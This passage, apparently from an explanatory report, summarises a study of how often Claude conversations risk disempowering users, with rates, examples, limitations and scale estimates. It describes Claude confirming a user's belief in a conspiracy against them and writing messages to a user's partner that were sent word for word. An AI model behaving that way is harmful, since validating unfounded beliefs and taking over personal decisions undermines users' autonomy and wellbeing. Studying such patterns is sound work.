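Milder cases were much more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. Rates were highest in conversations about personal subjects such as relationships. In some severe cases, Claude confirmed a user's belief in a conspiracy against them. In others, it wrote a complete message to a user's partner, and the user appeared to send it word for word.

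Many of these users had asked Claude to tell them what to do and accepted the answer with little argument. They were not fighting the system for control, so a count of refused instructions would have missed them. Their ratings were generally favorable but fell below average where there were signs that a user had acted on Claude's advice or adopted its judgments. Some of those who sent messages written by Claude said afterward that they regretted it and that the words had not sounded like them.

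The study measures the potential for harm more than harm itself, because its data usually didn't show what people did after a conversation ended. An automated system had to judge whether someone's values were authentic, which is difficult even for a friend. The data cover only one company's consumer product. The study found that potentially disempowering conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but this finding relies on conversations that users had chosen to rate. The increase might come from changes in who gave ratings, from people trusting AI with more personal problems, or from changes in the models.

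Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but a service with hundreds of millions of conversations a week would still produce hundreds of thousands of them. The rate also doesn't show how the cases are distributed among users. A thousand severe cases could come from a thousand people who each had one such conversation, or from a much smaller group who had come to rely on Claude for most of their decisions.
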